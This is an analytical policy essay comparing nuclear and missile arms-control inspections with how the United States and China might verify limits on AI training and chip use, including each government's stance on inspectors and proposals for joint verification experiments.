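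The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. Early in the talks, Washington proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides eventually agreed to more limited visits and to permanent monitoring of one factory in each country. A banned Soviet missile looked much like a permitted one, so the Americans developed a scanner that could tell them apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

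Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring had been adequate, thanks mostly to satellites and other intelligence. But detecting the violation did not bring Russia back into compliance.

### Which case AI resembles

Satellites can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips, as they can a missile silo, because both are large and slow to build. A secret experiment on a few dozen chips would be harder to detect, more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed hidden in ordinary-looking laboratories until an insider revealed it.

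The IAEA's inspections are probably the closest overall match for verifying a limit on AI training. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert uranium and plutonium from power stations to bombs, much as AI inspectors would account for chips that have both permitted and forbidden uses. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected plant in about 50 years. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites that the IAEA's original inspections missed. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to declared ones.

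After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA obtained wider powers. In countries that accept them, inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under these stronger rules, though only Iran has seriously tested them. The checks can also be slow. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under the rules had undeclared nuclear activities.

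Baker reaches the same conclusion about the strongest monitoring used for missile limits and for bans on nuclear tests. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because few states have attempted serious cheating under those systems. Neither Washington nor Moscow, for example, appears to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. A clean record could mean that monitoring deterred states from cheating, that they had little reason to cheat, or that someone cheated without being caught.

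AI inspectors would have one advantage over the IAEA, since far fewer companies make advanced chips than mine and process uranium. But enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and AI research leaves nothing comparable. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer was doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that trained experts can independently check the physical measurements behind nuclear treaties, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. This objection is strongest against rules about what a model may do and weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can still count.

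The comparison between computing power and uranium also weakens over time. The IAEA has assumed for decades that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but the computing needed for a dangerous AI model falls every year as methods improve. A limit on AI that at first resembles a nuclear agreement could come to resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, with informants as the main source of evidence.

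Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules for training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He argues that if governments first developed affordable chip checks that protect secrets, and set up a limited inspection system with powers they could quickly expand, they would face problems no worse than those they overcame in nuclear arms control. Nuclear inspections also expanded in stages. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear sites and only later looked for hidden ones. American and Soviet inspectors visited intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

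History supports the sequence, but the pace is a problem. The IAEA took about three decades to move from inspecting reactors to searching for hidden sites, and it gained its strongest powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. An AI agreement might collapse after a similar failure, before the parties could learn from it.

### What Washington and Beijing think of inspectors

Neither government appears to have published a position on letting foreign inspectors into AI data centres. The September agreement, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported it, covered a dialogue and an incident channel but not inspections.

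Beijing has been hostile to slowing AI development. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed their calls as "fearmongering". In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attributes this hostility partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. He thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

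Chinese statements on nuclear weapons give a better idea of what Beijing might say about inspections. Its diplomats have long argued that transparency must not reduce any country's security and must allow for differences in strength. Chinese scholars, including Li Bin of Tsinghua University, have explained that a small arsenal survives partly because an enemy does not know its size or location, so openness endangers the weaker side more. In 2020 Fu Cong, then China's chief arms-control official, said China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if Washington first cut its arsenal to China's level, which he knew it would not do.

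The same reasoning could apply to AI. If China has fewer advanced chips, Washington would learn from a complete count how far behind China was and where export controls hurt most. The United States would be more exposed to theft, because its laboratories probably have more methods worth stealing.

China does accept some inspections, though. It has hosted hundreds of visits by international chemical weapons inspectors, and in 2002 it became the first recognised nuclear-weapon state to bring into force an agreement giving the IAEA wider powers. In both cases an international body does the inspecting, which suggests that Beijing might accept such a body more readily than a team of Americans. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor as a way round the trade-off. But both governments would have to trust the monitor to report cheating and to keep spies out, and spies did get into the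 inspections in Iraq.

The United States has often supported inspections most strongly when other countries would be inspected. During the Cold War, Washington believed it had more to gain from inspections than Moscow did, because America's open society already gave Moscow a lot of information. Yet it backed away from its own proposal for inspections under the INF treaty. After the Soviet biological programme came to light, it also opposed routine inspections under the biological weapons convention, largely to protect its own biodefence research.

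American AI companies may be more willing than their government to let outsiders in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed independent evaluators. Anton Leicht explains in the same Carnegie article that they would work inside AI companies, with access to unreleased models, logs and staff communications. A company that already hosts American evaluators would find it easier to admit a few international ones.

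Washington could also go first by offering to open some American commercial data centres to inspection. When other countries complained that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear-weapon states offered to let the IAEA inspect their own commercial plants, which reportedly did much to ease the complaint. An American offer would test whether Beijing mainly objects to unequal exposure or to any limit on AI.

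### Verification research as a first step

The two governments could study how to check a limit before they agree on one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider the risks that such work could make AI more powerful, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment. They conclude that verification research and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

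In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI safety for years. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the foreign country where American researchers had the most co-authors.

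The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They wanted to compare ways of estimating the size of an explosion, because doubts about those estimates had held up two treaties the governments had signed in the 1970s. Both entered into force in 1990.

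An AI version could be much cheaper. American and Chinese engineers could train a published model on a few hundred chips. The two teams would take turns hiding forbidden work among the permitted jobs while the other tried to detect it. Neither side would have to expose a secret model, and each would see for itself how often the sensors missed violations or raised false alarms.

Such tests would also teach both governments how to fool the sensors. That is a real drawback, but a government should not rely on equipment that works only while its rival doesn't understand it. Deciding what to build is a harder problem, because American and Chinese engineers would have to start before their governments had chosen a rule. The scientists of 1988 already had two signed treaties and knew exactly what they needed to measure.
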